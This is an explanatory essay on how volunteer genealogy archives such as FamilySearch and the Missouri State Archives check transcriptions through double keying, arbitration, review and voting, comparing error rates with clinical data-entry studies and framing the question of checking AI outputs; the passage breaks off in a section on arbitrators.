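# Double keying and arbitration in volunteer archive indexing, and what they teach about checking AI outputs

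## How do volunteer archives check their transcriptions?

Archive indexing means typing selected facts from historical records, mostly names, dates and places, into a searchable database. The typing is called keying. In some projects, volunteers key only certain fields of a form, such as surname, age and birthplace, while in others they key every word on the page to produce a full transcription. They usually work from scanned images. Until someone keys an image, a family historian can find a name on it only by reading through the pages one at a time.

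Archives turn to volunteers because there is so much to transcribe. FamilySearch, a non-profit genealogy organisation sponsored by The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, runs the largest effort. Around 2012 its volunteers typed about half a million names a day, according to the Church's Mormon Newsroom, or some 180 million a year. FamilySearch planned to publish 380 million new images in the same year, so the volunteers would have fallen behind even if each image had held only one name. Many images hold far more. The 1940 US census had about 131 million names on 3.8 million images, according to Legacy Family Tree's *1940 U.S. Census Index is Now Complete* (2012), or roughly 34 names per image.

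Volunteer archives have too many records for experts to check every transcription. In December 2025, Genea-Musings (2025), a blog that tracks FamilySearch's collections, counted more than 5.8 billion images that users could browse but nobody had indexed or transcribed. At one image a minute, which is optimistic for a census page, checking that backlog would take an expert about 97 million hours, or 48,000 working years of 2,000 hours each. Archives therefore publish transcriptions that no expert has read, and they try to organize the volunteers' work so that many of the errors are still found.

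### From the punched card to the online batch

The best-known way to check transcriptions began in offices. Herman Hollerith chose punched cards to hold the data of the 1890 US census, with one card per person, according to Columbia University Computing History's *IBM Key Punches*. A card with a wrong hole looks much like a correct one, and proofreading thousands of them by eye is impractical, so the usual remedy was to type everything again. IBM first made its 056 Card Verifier in 1949, according to IT History Society's *IBM 056 Card Verifier* (2015). The machine resembled a card punch but made no data holes. An operator fed in the finished cards and retyped the same source documents, and the verifier checked each keystroke against the hole already there. It notched the card above any column that did not match, or on the right-hand edge if every column matched.

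Offices tried to give the two passes to different people. Columbia University Computing History's *The IBM 026 Key Punch* says this was meant to limit systematic errors. A recollection on a Computer History Museum page explains that someone who verifies their own cards may make the same mistake twice and so approve the error. It adds that verification doubled the work and the price. Banks and the military paid for it, but Columbia apparently did not, since a mispunched card there would lose a student a few marks at most.

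In double keying, two readers transcribe the same record without seeing each other's work, and a person or program compares the results. The method suited volunteers of The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, who had been copying records in some form since 1921 (Mormon Newsroom, *Family History Volunteers Reach Billion Record Milestone*). By the late 1980s, about 15,000 of them were processing some fifteen million names a year in local centres, according to the Church's *Name Extraction Milestone* (1989).

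Latter-day Saint volunteers' most heavily checked project may have been the Ellis Island passenger lists, which they typed between 1993 and 2000. Deseret News' *Ellis Island immigrant extraction project of mammoth dimensions* reports that two people keyed each record, a computer compared the two versions, and an auditor then checked every name in every entry. Next, a computer ran a random audit, volunteers redid any material with too many errors, and Church headquarters audited everything again. The work took 5.6 million hours for 24 million immigrants, or about 14 minutes per immigrant. FamilySearch Indexing, which moved the volunteers' indexing online in 2006, kept the two keyers and the comparison but dropped the auditor who checked every name.

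### One line of the 1940 census

Suppose a census taker wrote a line for David Broyle, aged 3, born in Ohio, and left the column for his residence in 1935 empty because David had not yet been born.

Volunteer A downloads a batch of one or more images that takes perhaps 30 to 60 minutes to index. *Quick Start to FamilySearch Indexing* (FamilySearch, 2013) describes the next steps. The image appears at the top of A's screen and a form at the bottom. The main rule for volunteers is to type what they see, using a question mark for one illegible letter and an asterisk for several. The program underlines any entry missing from its lists of common names and places, and A must review each underlined entry before submitting the batch. The entry may well be right, because the lists are short and many names are unusual. A cannot get the batch back after submitting it.

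In double keying, two volunteers transcribe the same image without seeing each other's work. Software then compares the two versions, and a third volunteer, the arbitrator, settles any differences.

| Field | What the census taker wrote | A | B | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Given name | David | David | Daniel | Arbitrator chooses David |
| Surname | Broyle | Boyle | Boyle | Readings match; Boyle goes into the index |
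| Age | 3 | 3 | 3 | Readings match |
| Birthplace | Ohio | Ohio | Ohio | Readings match |
| Residence in 1935 | (nothing) | Blank | Same House | Arbitrator chooses Blank |

The line is invented, but indexers do make these mistakes. In *Notes from a 1940 Census Arbitrator*, Crow gives David versus Daniel as the typical dispute, complains about people who fill in a 1935 residence for children under five, and recalls an arbitrator who changed a correct Broyle to Boyle. The arbitrator can reject both readings and type a third. FamilySearch keeps both indexers' values and the arbitrator's, and at that time indexers could look up where an arbitrator had overruled them.

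A batch goes straight to publication if A and B agree on all of it, but in most batches they differ somewhere, according to FamilySearch's *The Key to Unlocking Their Stories* (2013). Volunteers can read well and still differ on most pages. If two readers agree on 99% of fields and their disagreements fall at random, the chance that they match on a whole page of 40 lines with five fields each is 0.99 to the power of 200, or about 13%. Batches with disagreements must wait for an arbitrator before FamilySearch can publish them. In 2013 this queue held nearly four million images, with some 10 million people on them.

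### The other designs

Ben Brumfield, who runs the transcription platform FromThePage, catalogued the alternatives in *Quality Control for Crowdsourced Transcription* (2012). He separates projects that keep one transcription and amend it from projects that collect several and compare them. The choice depends largely on the material. Software can easily tell whether two people typed the same surname, but two transcriptions of a long letter will differ in dozens of trivial ways, such as spacing or punctuation. Even when they broadly agree, someone has to decide which to keep.

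The cheapest design is single keying, in which one volunteer types the record and the archive publishes it.

Under sequential review, a second reader compares the first reader's transcription with the image and corrects it. FamilySearch switched to this method when it moved indexing into the web browser. FamilySearch said that at least one reviewer had to go through each batch, and a volunteer on the FamilySearch Community forum explained that a batch with enough changes went to another review. Reading is quicker than typing, and the archive has a usable text after the first pass. Records still have to wait for a reviewer, and more than 7.7 million indexed records were waiting at one point, according to the blog LDS365. The more serious problem is that the reviewer starts with an answer already on the screen. If a page comes back unchanged, the archive cannot tell whether the reviewer read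 it carefully or hardly at all.

One project, Written Rummage, paid online workers about eight cents a page to transcribe nineteenth-century diaries, then added extra words to the transcriptions before sending them to proofreaders. If a proofreader removed the planted words, the project assumed that the real mistakes had been corrected too. Brumfield concedes that removing them may show only that the proofreader made an honest effort. A proofreader can easily spot a stray word in the middle of a sentence and still miss a misread name, such as "Boyle" for "Broyle", because it looks normal.

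A project can also collect three or more independent readings and take a vote. Old Weather, in which volunteers transcribe old ships' logs, began with ten readings of each page. Its organisers found that they could not distinguish the results of three readings from those of ten, and cut the number. In *On Improving Error & Quality in Crowdsourced Transcription*, a discussion published by Bastida (2022), Austin Mast of Florida State University described a biology project that also stopped asking for ten, because readers of specimen labels tended to converge after about three transcriptions. Voting depends on the readers not conferring. Brumfield believed that reCAPTCHA, which had web users decipher scanned words, counted votes in a similar way, and that this allowed members of the message board 4chan to exploit it.

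In open community revision, as on Wikipedia, anyone may change the text at any time, and a log of every edit lets the project undo vandalism. Brumfield has seen corrections arrive two decades after the first version, one of them from somebody who knew that "drugget" was a coarse cloth for covering tobacco beds. Other projects eventually stop accepting changes. At Transcribe Bentham, staff check a volunteer's page and lock it once it is good enough.

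Expert escalation sends whatever the volunteers cannot settle to a specialist, as the last stage of another design. John Dougan, of the Missouri State Archives, described his institution's version in a talk with Brumfield. Two volunteers key each death certificate. If their readings differ, a third volunteer keys it afresh, whereas a FamilySearch arbitrator would choose between the two. If the third reading matches either of the others, that reading stands. Otherwise, a staff member picks one of the three or types a new one. About 65% of certificates pass at the first comparison, and about 15% reach the staff.

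| Design | Who sees what | When a human looks again | Which errors can pass unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single keying | One reader sees the image | Only if a user reports a mistake | Any error |
| Sequential review | The second reader sees the image and the first reader's text | Every time | Errors plausible enough for the reviewer to accept |
| Double keying with arbitration | Two readers see only the image; the arbitrator sees the image and both readings | When the two readings differ | The same error from both readers; a wrong ruling by the arbitrator |
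| Three or more readings with a vote | Each reader sees only the image | When no reading wins | An error that most of the readers make |
| Open community revision | Each visitor sees the image and the latest text | When a visitor chooses to | Errors on pages that nobody revisits; mistaken "corrections" |
| Expert escalation | The specialist sees the image and the rival readings | When volunteers cannot settle the matter | Errors on which the volunteers agreed; the specialist's own mistakes |

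### Counting errors

Comparing these designs requires a truth set, which is a sample transcribed with special care and used as the standard. There are several ways to count errors against it, and they can produce very different results.

The field error rate is the share of fields with a wrong value. The character error rate (CER) is the smallest number of single-character replacements, deletions and insertions needed to turn the transcription into the correct text, divided by the number of characters in the correct text. The word error rate (WER) is calculated the same way, using whole words instead of characters.

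The index now has "David Boyle 3 Ohio" where the truth set has "David Broyle 3 Ohio". It is missing one of the 19 characters, counting spaces, so the character error rate (CER) is 1/19, or about 5%. One of the four words is wrong, so the word error rate (WER) is 25%. The record has five fields, including the correctly blank residence, and one is wrong, so the field error rate is 20%. An archive that counts whole records would report an error rate of 100% for this sample. An accuracy figure is hard to interpret without knowing which of these measures it uses.

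None of these metrics measures harm to searchers either. Among the Missouri certificates, Brumfield found a Melvin Jewel whom a volunteer had entered as "Nekvub Hewek" because their right hand was one key out of place. Six of the twelve characters are wrong, a CER of 50%, but the field error rate counts each of those two names the same as it counts Boyle. When Crow searched FamilySearch for John Broyle, the results also included John Boyle, but a similar search for Melvin Jewel is unlikely to find Nekvub Hewek. CER can also understate harm, since one wrong digit in a year of birth is a small edit that may put a person in the wrong century.

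### Agreement and accuracy

Most projects have no verified answers for most of their records, so they can observe only agreement, the share of items on which two readers give the same answer, which can differ from accuracy. FamilySearch's old system sent indexers a percentage showing how often the arbitrator had agreed with them, as a veteran volunteer pointed out in Olachea-Segura's forum thread *Where do I find accuracy of indexing projects* (2021). Many indexers mistook it for an accuracy score. The genealogist Randall Seaver reviewed 13 entries on which arbitrators had marked him down. In *FamilySearch Indexing Challenges* (2012), he judged that he had been right on 10 of them, including a blank line for which the arbitrator had entered a line number. That count deserves some caution because he was marking his own work, but each disagreement lowered his score by the same amount whether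 he or the arbitrator was right.

Here, a transcription is accurate if it matches the document, even where the document is wrong. When the Old Weather team mapped its ships, some appeared on the map to jump from the Indian Ocean to the Himalayas and back. The transcribers had copied correctly, but the officer of the watch had written the wrong compass direction.

Agreement can even rise as the results get worse. If two readers each get 95 fields out of 100 right and their mistakes fall on different fields, they disagree on 10, and a perfect arbitrator corrects them all. If they make the same five mistakes, they agree on all 100 fields, so the arbitrator never sees the record and five errors go into the index. Comparing the two readings cannot reveal these shared errors.

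Volunteers are much more likely to share some mistakes than others. Two people will hardly ever misplace the same hand on the keyboard while typing the same name. But an odd capital H that led one Missouri volunteer to type Welcenia for Helcenia could easily mislead the next, and so could the habit of "correcting" Annettie to the more common Annette. The web form could also cause shared mistakes, because every volunteer used it and it asked for the surviving spouse in a different order from the certificate. Mast's project tested this by accident when a fault replaced thousands of images with a single plant label, which volunteers transcribed 2,820 times. They seldom misspelled "Sedum" but often misspelled "integrifolium". Brumfield's sample of a thousand Missouri errors contains a handful in which he sided with the lone reader against the consensus. The sample can't show how often everyone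 was wrong together, because he drew it from transcriptions that the comparison had already marked as errors.

The shortage of qualified readers that led to all these designs has since spread well beyond archives. In 2024 FamilySearch's AI indexed 1.5 billion images containing nearly 10 billion names, according to a notice quoted by Bill's Family History Center (2025), and volunteers now review its work. At their 2012 pace, volunteers would have needed more than fifty years to get through those names. AI models that translate, write code or read medical scans also produce work faster than experts can check it, sometimes in fields with few experts. Would a second independent reading, a vote, a reviewer or an arbitrator catch these models' errors, as they catch some of the volunteers' errors?

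## How many errors does each design leave?

The most direct test of these designs used FamilySearch's own volunteers. By 2013 millions of images were waiting for an arbitrator, which raised the question of whether a second full keying was worth the labour. In *Quality control mechanisms for crowdsourcing*, Hansen, Schone and colleagues (2013) compared sequential review with double keying and arbitration on 2,000 images of the 1930 US census. They bought a transcription of the images as the truth set and audited it, so they could count errors as well as disagreements.

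Ancestry, a commercial genealogy company, had already indexed the 1930 US census, but its index could not have served as a fully independent check on FamilySearch's. *FamilySearch Indexing Update* (2010) explains that FamilySearch used Ancestry's index as one of its two keyings for many fields. Some volunteers typed only the eight fields that Ancestry lacked, such as sex, race and marital status, while others typed every field for comparison with Ancestry's.

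Both designs left fewer errors than single keying, and double keying with arbitration left slightly fewer than review. But review took much less time, because going over an existing transcription took about half as long as typing a new one. If it takes an hour to key a batch, keying and reviewing it takes an hour and a half, while double keying takes two hours plus the arbitrator's time. In 1,000 hours, volunteers could key and review about 667 such batches, or double key and arbitrate fewer than 500.

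Reviewers missed more errors than the arbitration process did, but they also introduced fewer. Arbitration probably introduces more because the second keyer makes mistakes too. Each mistake creates a dispute over a field that the first keyer may have had right, and the arbitrator sometimes picks the wrong entry. In an invented example, the first volunteer gets 50 of 1,000 fields wrong. If a reviewer corrects 30 of them and spoils 2 others, 22 errors remain. If a second keyer and an arbitrator correct 36 and spoil 6, 20 remain. The two processes can therefore leave nearly the same number of errors.

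Hansen and colleagues also tried sending the reviewed data to an arbitrator, but this did not improve accuracy. That makes sense if the arbitrator rules only on fields that the reviewer changed. Most of those changes will be right, so the arbitrator has few to reverse and never sees the errors that the reviewer missed.

The experiment's main limit is that its reviewers were new to the task, while double keying was already routine at FamilySearch. With practice, the reviewers might have caught more errors, or become faster and less careful. The 1930 census also has printed columns and short answers, and a second keying might help more or less with a parish register in difficult handwriting. The volunteers' experience and native language matter too, so another group might produce a different margin.

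Truth sets contain errors as well. If whoever compiled the truth set misread "Broyle" as "Boyle", a volunteer who makes the same mistake is marked correct, and a volunteer who reads the name properly is marked wrong. A few such errors hardly affect a comparison between a good design and a terrible one, but they matter more when two designs' results are as close as these were.

### Typing from a clear form

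Clinical researchers have measured keying errors for decades because a mistyped value can distort the result of a trial. In *Error Rates of Data Processing Methods in Clinical Research*, Garza, Williams and colleagues (2023) pooled error rates from papers published between 1978 and 2008. They found 93 suitable papers and kept 84 after removing outliers. The rates below all give errors as a share of fields.

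| Method | Pooled error rate (95% confidence interval) | Lowest and highest rates |
|---|---|---|
| Single entry: one person types from a structured form | 0.29% (0.24–0.35) | 0.04%–6.50% |
| Double entry: two people type independently and a third settles differences | 0.14% (0.08–0.20) | 0.04%–0.33% |
| Optical scanning: software reads the form | 0.74% (0.21–1.60) | 0.02%–3.58% |
| Medical record abstraction: a person looks for the facts in a patient's records | 6.57% (5.51–7.72) | 0.70%–27.84% |

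Double entry in these trials, which is essentially FamilySearch's old design, left about half as many errors as single entry. If two typists each get 0.29% of fields wrong and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on the same field only about eight times in a million. The pooled error rate for double entry is 1,400 in a million, so nearly all of the remaining errors must have some other cause, such as a mistake that both typists were prone to make, a wrong ruling by the third person, or a fault that arose before typing began.

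Even the halving is uncertain, because only eight of the papers had any comparator and the rest reported the error rate of whatever method they happened to use. Trials that used double entry may have been more careful in other ways, or may have had harder data. Garza and colleagues also point out that different rules for counting errors and fields can change a rate by a factor of two or more, which is as large as the gap between single and double entry. They think journals and authors tend to report the lower rates, so the true rates are probably higher.

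It is better to try several methods on the same forms. Paulsen, Overgaard and Lauritsen (2012), in *Quality of Data Entry Using Single Entry, Double Entry and Automated Forms*, did this with 398 questionnaires from 200 Danish hip-replacement patients. Most questions had boxes to tick, but for one, patients rated their health by writing a number from 0 to 100.

| Material | Fields | Errors, single entry | Errors, double entry | Errors, scanner |
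|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ticked boxes | 21,608 | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| Handwritten digits | 297 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

On the ticked boxes, double entry removed seven errors out of eight. This is much better than the pooled figures suggest, and chance is unlikely to explain it (p = 0.02). The handwritten digits are less informative. Double entry left one error in 297 fields, so its true error rate could be anywhere from 0.01% to 1.86%, and the differences between the methods could easily be due to chance. Still, single entry had an error rate of 0.67% on the digits, about 18 times its rate of 0.04% on the boxes.

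The scanner's result partly reflects human help. When the software could not interpret an answer, it stopped until an operator entered the right code. This happened for 20% of the handwritten numbers, but for no more than about 2% of the items on any tick-box scale.

Paulsen and colleagues also had no truth set like the one Hansen's team used. They counted a value as correct if all three methods gave it, and checked the paper forms only where the methods differed. If the scanner and everyone entering the data read a patient's 1 as a 7, the error does not appear in their figures.

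Some clinical projects treat agreement as accuracy. *Development of a data collection and management system in West Africa* describes a study in which staff at each of four sites entered more than a million values twice. Initial error rates ranged from 0.015% of values at one site to 2.12% at another. After a supervisor had confirmed and corrected the differences, the reported error rate at every site was zero, but this meant only that no known disagreements remained. Double entry can still leave real errors behind. *Text data extraction for a prospective, research-focused data mart* compared double-entry chart review with automatic extraction of lung-function results and found six errors in 1,100 manually entered values, about 0.5%. Five were typing errors, in such things as test dates and patients' record numbers. In the sixth, someone had coded a man as a woman.

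### Why old handwriting is harder

Double keying would leave more errors in an archive's index than the 0.14% it leaves in clinical trials. A clerk with a clear form only has to look at the right box and press the right keys, while a volunteer with an old census also has to work out what the census taker wrote. Names are especially hard to work out. Readers can often guess an illegible word in ordinary prose from the rest of the sentence, but little on a census line helps them decide whether a man was called Boyle or Broyle, since both are real surnames.

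Four trials of a treatment for intestinal worms make it possible to separate the typing from the judgement (Vlaminck, Cools and colleagues, 2020, *An in-depth report of quality control on Kato-Katz and data entry*). Laboratory staff counted worm eggs on microscope slides and wrote the counts on paper forms, which two clerks then typed up independently. The clerks differed on 201 of 28,980 entries, or about 0.7%. That total includes both clerks' entries for each count, so they differed on about 1.4% of the counts.

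A second microscopist, who did not know the first one's results, also re-examined 450 of the slides. On each slide, the readers counted the eggs of three kinds of worm separately. They disagreed on about 5% of these counts, even though the rules ignored small differences. On a slide with up to 100 eggs, for example, two counts disagreed only if they differed by more than ten or if only one reader had found any eggs. People disagreed roughly four times as often about what was on the slide as about what was on the form. The staff knew that someone would check their work, so both rates may be lower than usual.

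When two microscopists disagreed, a third examined the slide, and the project kept whichever of the first two counts was closer to the third. These corrections barely changed most of the trials' results. The exception was hookworm in Tanzania, where the share of children with moderate or heavy infections rose from 1.6% to 3.8%.

Medical record abstraction is the closest clinical equivalent to archive indexing, because an abstractor has to find the relevant fact in a patient's records, decide what it means and copy it into a form. The pooled error rate for abstraction is 6.57%, about 23 times the rate for single entry from a structured form. The lowest error rate among the abstraction studies in the sample was 0.70%, which is higher than the highest rate among the double-entry studies, 0.33%.

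Garza and colleagues cite error rates of 16.4% to 30.0% for human inspection in other fields, and suspect that checking data by eye works less well than programmed checks on the screen. If sequential reviewers of transcriptions resemble those inspectors, it is not surprising that Hansen's reviewers missed more errors than a second keyer and an arbitrator did.

### The claim of 99.95%

In 2012, Zarndt gave librarians a much more favorable figure in *Putting the world's cultural heritage online with crowdsourcing*, where he described FamilySearch Indexing's accuracy as "typically > 99.95%". His slides include no method and do not specify whether the figure refers to characters, fields or records.

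If the figure refers to fields, volunteers got one field in 2,000 wrong, or one error every ten census pages at 200 fields per page. That would mean volunteers reading the handwriting of hundreds of different census takers made about a third as many errors as clinical staff using double entry on structured forms, which is very hard to believe.

The figure is a little more plausible if it refers to characters. Elsewhere in the same talk, Zarndt multiplies character accuracies to get word accuracy. If each character is right 90% of the time, a five-letter word is right 0.9⁵, or 59%, of the time. By the same method, if 99.95% of characters are right, about 0.65% of 13-letter names contain an error.

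A genealogist's check suggests that the real error rate was much higher. Genea-Musings' *1940 US Census Comparisons* (2012) looked up a small sample in two indexes of the 1940 census and found an error rate of 12% in FamilySearch's, which volunteers had double keyed, and 23% in Ancestry's. The sample was informal, and a different set of families could have changed either rate by several points, but a result of 12% would be extremely unlikely if the true rate was 0.65%. Even if every wrong name in the sample had only one wrong letter out of 13, the character accuracy would be about 99.1%, which means 18 times as many errors as Zarndt's figure allows.

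The 99.95% may have come from an internal audit with its own way of counting, but the indexers never saw such an audit. A volunteer in Olachea-Segura's thread recalled that FamilySearch "didn't really 'do' an accuracy report".

Testing a claim like this also takes a lot of work. At one error in 2,000 fields, a sample of 1,000 fields will probably contain no errors, and a checker would need about 40,000 fields to expect even 20. The truth set would have to be more accurate than the volunteers' work. If its makers got one field in 1,000 wrong, their mistakes would outnumber the volunteers' by two to one.

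### Missouri's death certificates

Before it adopted double keying, the Missouri State Archives made its first index of death certificates by having volunteers single-key an index that the state's Vital Records division had printed years earlier. According to *Mistakes We Make* (Brumfield and Dougan, 2022), about 10% of the printed index was wrong, which the archive did not know. The volunteers' own mistakes added another 4% or 5%. Double keying would have helped with the volunteers' mistakes but not the printed errors, because two careful volunteers would both have copied those. The archive had to go back to the certificates to remove them.

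Volunteers now key from images of the certificates themselves, and a third volunteer steps in only when the first two differ. Since about 65% of certificates pass at the first comparison and about 15% go to staff, the third volunteer settles the remaining 20% or so.

Brumfield used these figures to estimate the error rate of single keying. The first two volunteers disagreed on 35% of certificates. If one of them was right each time, a volunteer working alone would have made a mistake on half of those, or about one in six of all certificates.

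That is probably an underestimate, because sometimes both volunteers are wrong in different ways. If every volunteer is equally likely to make a mistake on every certificate, a 65% match rate means that each gets about 81% of certificates entirely right (0.81 × 0.81 is roughly 0.65) and makes at least one error on nearly one in five. Neither calculation includes certificates on which both volunteers made the same mistake.

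The one-in-five error rate is per certificate, and each certificate in the 1970 project had 21 fields. Two volunteers who match on all 21 fields 65% of the time must agree on about 98% of individual fields. Each of them is therefore wrong on roughly 1% of fields, which is between three and four times the pooled rate for single entry in clinical trials. That is quite good for volunteers reading doctors' and clerks' handwriting.

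The same simple model predicts that about 10% of certificates will reach the staff, but about 15% do. The certificates that reach a third volunteer are harder than average, so that volunteer also does worse than usual. In the discussion that Bastida published, Dougan remarked that the archive's volunteer scores drop sharply when people are assigned to the third pass. An archive that judged its volunteers by raw error rates would therefore give the lowest ratings to those with the hardest work.

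Brumfield examined a thousand of the disputed readings and found the errors spread fairly evenly across several types. He had expected one type to dominate, most likely "corrections" of unusual names into common ones. Some volunteers misread a letter, some missed the tab key and put two names into one field, and some typed a word they had apparently heard on television. Of the 1,000 errors, 121 were eye skips, in which the volunteer looked up from the keyboard and read the wrong part of the certificate. In one of these, a father named Bartlow became Barton because the county's name was next to his and also began with "Bar".

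This spread helps to explain why a second keying works so well, since many of these are slips that two people will seldom make at the same point. It also means that no single software fix would be enough. Brumfield thought that highlighting the right part of the image for each field could eliminate almost all the eye skips, but these made up only about an eighth of his sample. Reading and typing together accounted for slightly more than half of the errors he could identify, and most of the rest were mental slips. The exercise convinced him that projects that need high accuracy and have the labour should do at least some double keying or double-checking.

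### Votes, shared drafts and sums

Notes from Nature, where volunteers transcribe the labels of museum specimens, collects at least three independent versions of every record. *The notes from nature tool for unlocking biodiversity records from museum records* reports that trained staff then go back to the problematic records. In a related project that Austin Mast described in Bastida's discussion, software marks the fields on which the three volunteers disagree, and an expert sees only those. If the volunteers agree on 98% of fields, the expert looks at the other 2%.

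*Maximizing human effort for analyzing scientific images* reports a test of majority voting on images of pressed plants, which volunteers annotated rather than transcribed. A single online volunteer was wrong 6.5% of the time and the majority of three was wrong 3.5% of the time, so voting removed a little under half of the errors. If the volunteers' mistakes had been independent, the majority would have been wrong only 1.2% of the time. Some images evidently misled several people at once, which made the extra votes less useful.

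The same researchers found that volunteers who worked in person were 2.8% more accurate than those who worked online. That is nearly as much as the project gained by tripling online readings. The in-person volunteers may have differed in other ways, such as motivation, but projects considering a third reader might first test whether better training helps.

With long documents, someone also has to merge the different versions. In most of its projects, the volunteer research platform Zooniverse keeps people from seeing each other's answers. Blickhan, Krawczyk and colleagues, in *Individual vs. Collaborative Methods of Crowdsourced Transcription*, tested this practice on the Boston Public Library's anti-slavery letters. For about seven months in 2018, one group of volunteers transcribed the letters line by line without seeing anyone else's work. A second group could open earlier volunteers'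 versions of each line and submit them unchanged, edit them or write their own. In both groups, software aligned the versions word by word and marked a line finished when, on average, at least three people agreed on each word.

An expert transcribed five letters (19 pages) as the truth set, and the researchers calculated the volunteers' character error rate on each page. The volunteers who could see earlier versions came closer to the expert's text on 14 pages, the independent volunteers came closer on four, and one page was a tie. The average difference was statistically significant (p = 0.021, on what appears to be a one-sided test).

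This seems to contradict the FamilySearch experiment, in which independent keying came out slightly ahead. But the software caused a good part of the independent group's trouble. On three pages the independent group did far worse than the other group, and on all three the program had merged lines it should have kept apart. Two of those pages came from a letter Charles Fitch wrote in the margins of a printed circular, where the lines of print were too close together for the program to separate. The program can also introduce errors when the volunteers are right. For one line, three people typed "I cannot think" and a fourth typed "I can not think". The program combined these into "I cannot not think", which nobody had written and which means the opposite.

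Even without those three pages, the volunteers who could see earlier work did better on 11 of the remaining 16. But the groups were not quite equivalent, because the researchers split logged-in volunteers between the two versions and sent everyone else to the independent one, which may therefore have had more casual visitors. Agreement also meant less among volunteers who could see earlier work. Accepting an earlier version unchanged counted as a vote for it, so three people could "agree" on a line that only the first had really read.

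The error rates were high by clinical standards. On the four pages where the independent volunteers did better, their character error rates ranged from 2.3% to 13.7%, compared with 2.4% to 13.8% for the other group. These are nineteenth-century letters full of deletions and insertions, so a rate of a few per cent may be respectable. It may also be low enough for a reader who only wants to search for a name.

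Some documents are much easier to check because they include figures calculated from their own data. *Hourly weather observations from the Scottish Highlands (1883–1904)* describes how volunteers transcribed about 2,100 images of printed weather records, many from the observatory on Ben Nevis. The temperature tables include daily maxima and minima and a monthly mean for each hour. If the mean of the transcribed values does not match the printed mean, at least one number is wrong, even if every volunteer read the numbers the same way.

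A check against the monthly mean can miss small errors. If someone misreads one day's temperature by ten degrees in a thirty-day month, the mean moves by a third of a degree, which should be visible. An error of one degree moves it by a thirtieth of a degree, which rounding may hide. Surnames have no comparable check, so archives of census pages and letters have to rely mostly on readers.

### What the checking costs

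Volunteer projects mainly need time, which is simplest to measure in keyings, where one keying is the work of entering a record once. On the FamilySearch experiment's timings, keying and reviewing a record takes about 1.5 keyings, while double keying takes 2 plus arbitration. Missouri's rule takes an average of 2.35 keyings per certificate, because 35% need a third, plus staff time on 15%. For a typical year's batch of about 53,000 certificates, that means about 18,500 third keyings and 8,000 staff decisions. The volunteers finish a year's certificates in four to six weeks.

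Commercial prices give a rough idea of what a second keying is worth. In 2012, Zarndt put outsourced transcription or correction at $0.35 to $1.20 per thousand characters. Keying the 1940 census once, at about 19 characters for each of its 131 million people, would therefore cost roughly $0.9 million to $3 million. Those prices were for newspaper text, and handwriting would presumably cost more.

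Brumfield and Dougan suggest that projects could double key only the most important fields, since a wrong surname probably matters more to a researcher than a wrong month of death. If a project double keyed five of 21 fields, and all fields took equally long, the work would be about 1.24 times that of single keying, plus arbitration.

The table below gives the main results. Rates in different rows are not directly comparable, because the material and the unit both change.

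| Design | Material | Errors | Labour per record | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single keying | Structured clinical forms | 0.29% of fields | 1 keying | Garza and colleagues |
| Single keying | Ticked boxes | 0.04% of fields | 1 keying | Paulsen and colleagues |
| Single keying | Missouri death certificates | About 1 in 6 certificates (projected) | 1 keying | Brumfield and Dougan |
| Sequential review | 1930 US census | Fewer than single keying | About 1.5 keyings | Hansen and colleagues |
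| Double keying with arbitration | 1930 US census | Slightly fewer than sequential review | 2 keyings plus arbitration | Hansen and colleagues |
| Double keying with arbitration | 1940 US census | 12% in a small informal sample | 2 keyings plus arbitration | Genea-Musings |
| Double keying with arbitration | Structured clinical forms | 0.14% of fields | 2 keyings plus arbitration | Garza and colleagues |
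| Double keying, then a third keying, then staff | Missouri death certificates | 35% of certificates in dispute after two keyings, 15% after three | 2.35 keyings plus staff time | Brumfield and Dougan |
| Majority of three | Images of pressed plants | 3.5% of annotations, against 6.5% for one volunteer | 3 annotations | *Maximizing human effort for analyzing scientific images* |
| Independent versions merged by software | Anti-slavery letters | Closer to the expert's text on 4 pages of 19 | At least 3 transcriptions of most lines | Blickhan and colleagues |
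| Earlier versions visible, then merged by software | Anti-slavery letters | Closer to the expert's text on 14 pages of 19 | At least 3 people for most lines, though later ones can accept or edit | Blickhan and colleagues |

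## Who settles the disagreements, and how reliable are they?

Double keying sends every disagreement to an arbitrator, so its accuracy depends on how often the arbitrator is right. Suppose a skilled volunteer gets 10 of 1,000 fields wrong and a less skilled one gets 50 wrong, all on different fields. Their readings differ on 60 fields. An arbitrator who is right 90% of the time leaves six errors, fewer than the skilled volunteer's 10. One who is right 80% of the time leaves 12, so the archive would have done better to publish the skilled volunteer's work unchecked.

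### How FamilySearch chose arbitrators

FamilySearch drew its arbitrators from its indexers and judged them mainly by how much they had indexed. The amount required is unclear, even within one project. Pape (2012), in *To Arbitrate or Not?*, reported an invitation after just over 100 batches and nearly 3,000 names, with a 98% score from earlier arbitrators. Tarr, in *Why I Became an Arbitrator*, describes asking a local group administrator for the job one day and having it the next. One of Tarr's readers applied with 4,500 names and was advised to try again at about 7,000. Another was turned down with 3,000 and again with 5,000, and never learned the requirement.

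FamilySearch's published minimum experience for arbitrators rose over time. In September 2013, FamilySearch wrote that arbitrators had traditionally indexed at least 200 batches or 2,000 names with high accuracy. By April 2015 the minimum was 4,000 records, according to a press release in NGS's *FamilySearch Indexing Holds First Worldwide Arbitration Event Starting Tomorrow!* (2015). A former arbitrator in Wood's forum thread *Need assistance with regaining my account* (2022) remembered 30,000 records being suggested in 2014, but that is so much higher than the published minimums that it may have been a local trainer's advice. When FamilySearch replaced arbitration with sequential review, it let volunteers review after only 1,000 records. At 40 lines a page, 1,000 census records fill 25 pages and 30,000 fill 750.

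Training varied just as much. Wood recalled two weeks of repeated tests before becoming an arbitrator, while Tarr watched a tutorial and read some blog posts. Pape never took up the invitation, because FamilySearch asked people outside the Church to complete extra steps.

The accuracy requirement was also weaker than it sounds, because the score measured only agreement with arbitrators. Someone who misunderstood a rule the same way they did would have scored well and qualified to join them.

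### What an arbitrator saw and did

The arbitrator saw the two indexers' versions side by side, according to The Honey Bee Buzz's *Arbitrator Training* (2016), a guide for Latter-day Saint indexers in Mesa, Arizona. The arbitrator could choose either reading, type a new one, or reject one indexer's whole batch if that person had left it unfinished or misunderstood the project. Someone else then keyed the rejected batch again, and the first indexer lost credit for it. Local administrators could see how many of an indexer's batches had been rejected, but the indexer could not.

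Before making any rulings, the arbitrator had to match the two indexers' records, person by person. If indexer A skipped the third person on a page, A's third line described the fourth person, and almost every field from there on seemed to be in dispute. Indexing OKC Stake's *Mark Your Calender* (2015) called matching the most important part of the job and warned that the program would not save an arbitrator's work unless the arbitrator clicked "finished" after matching.

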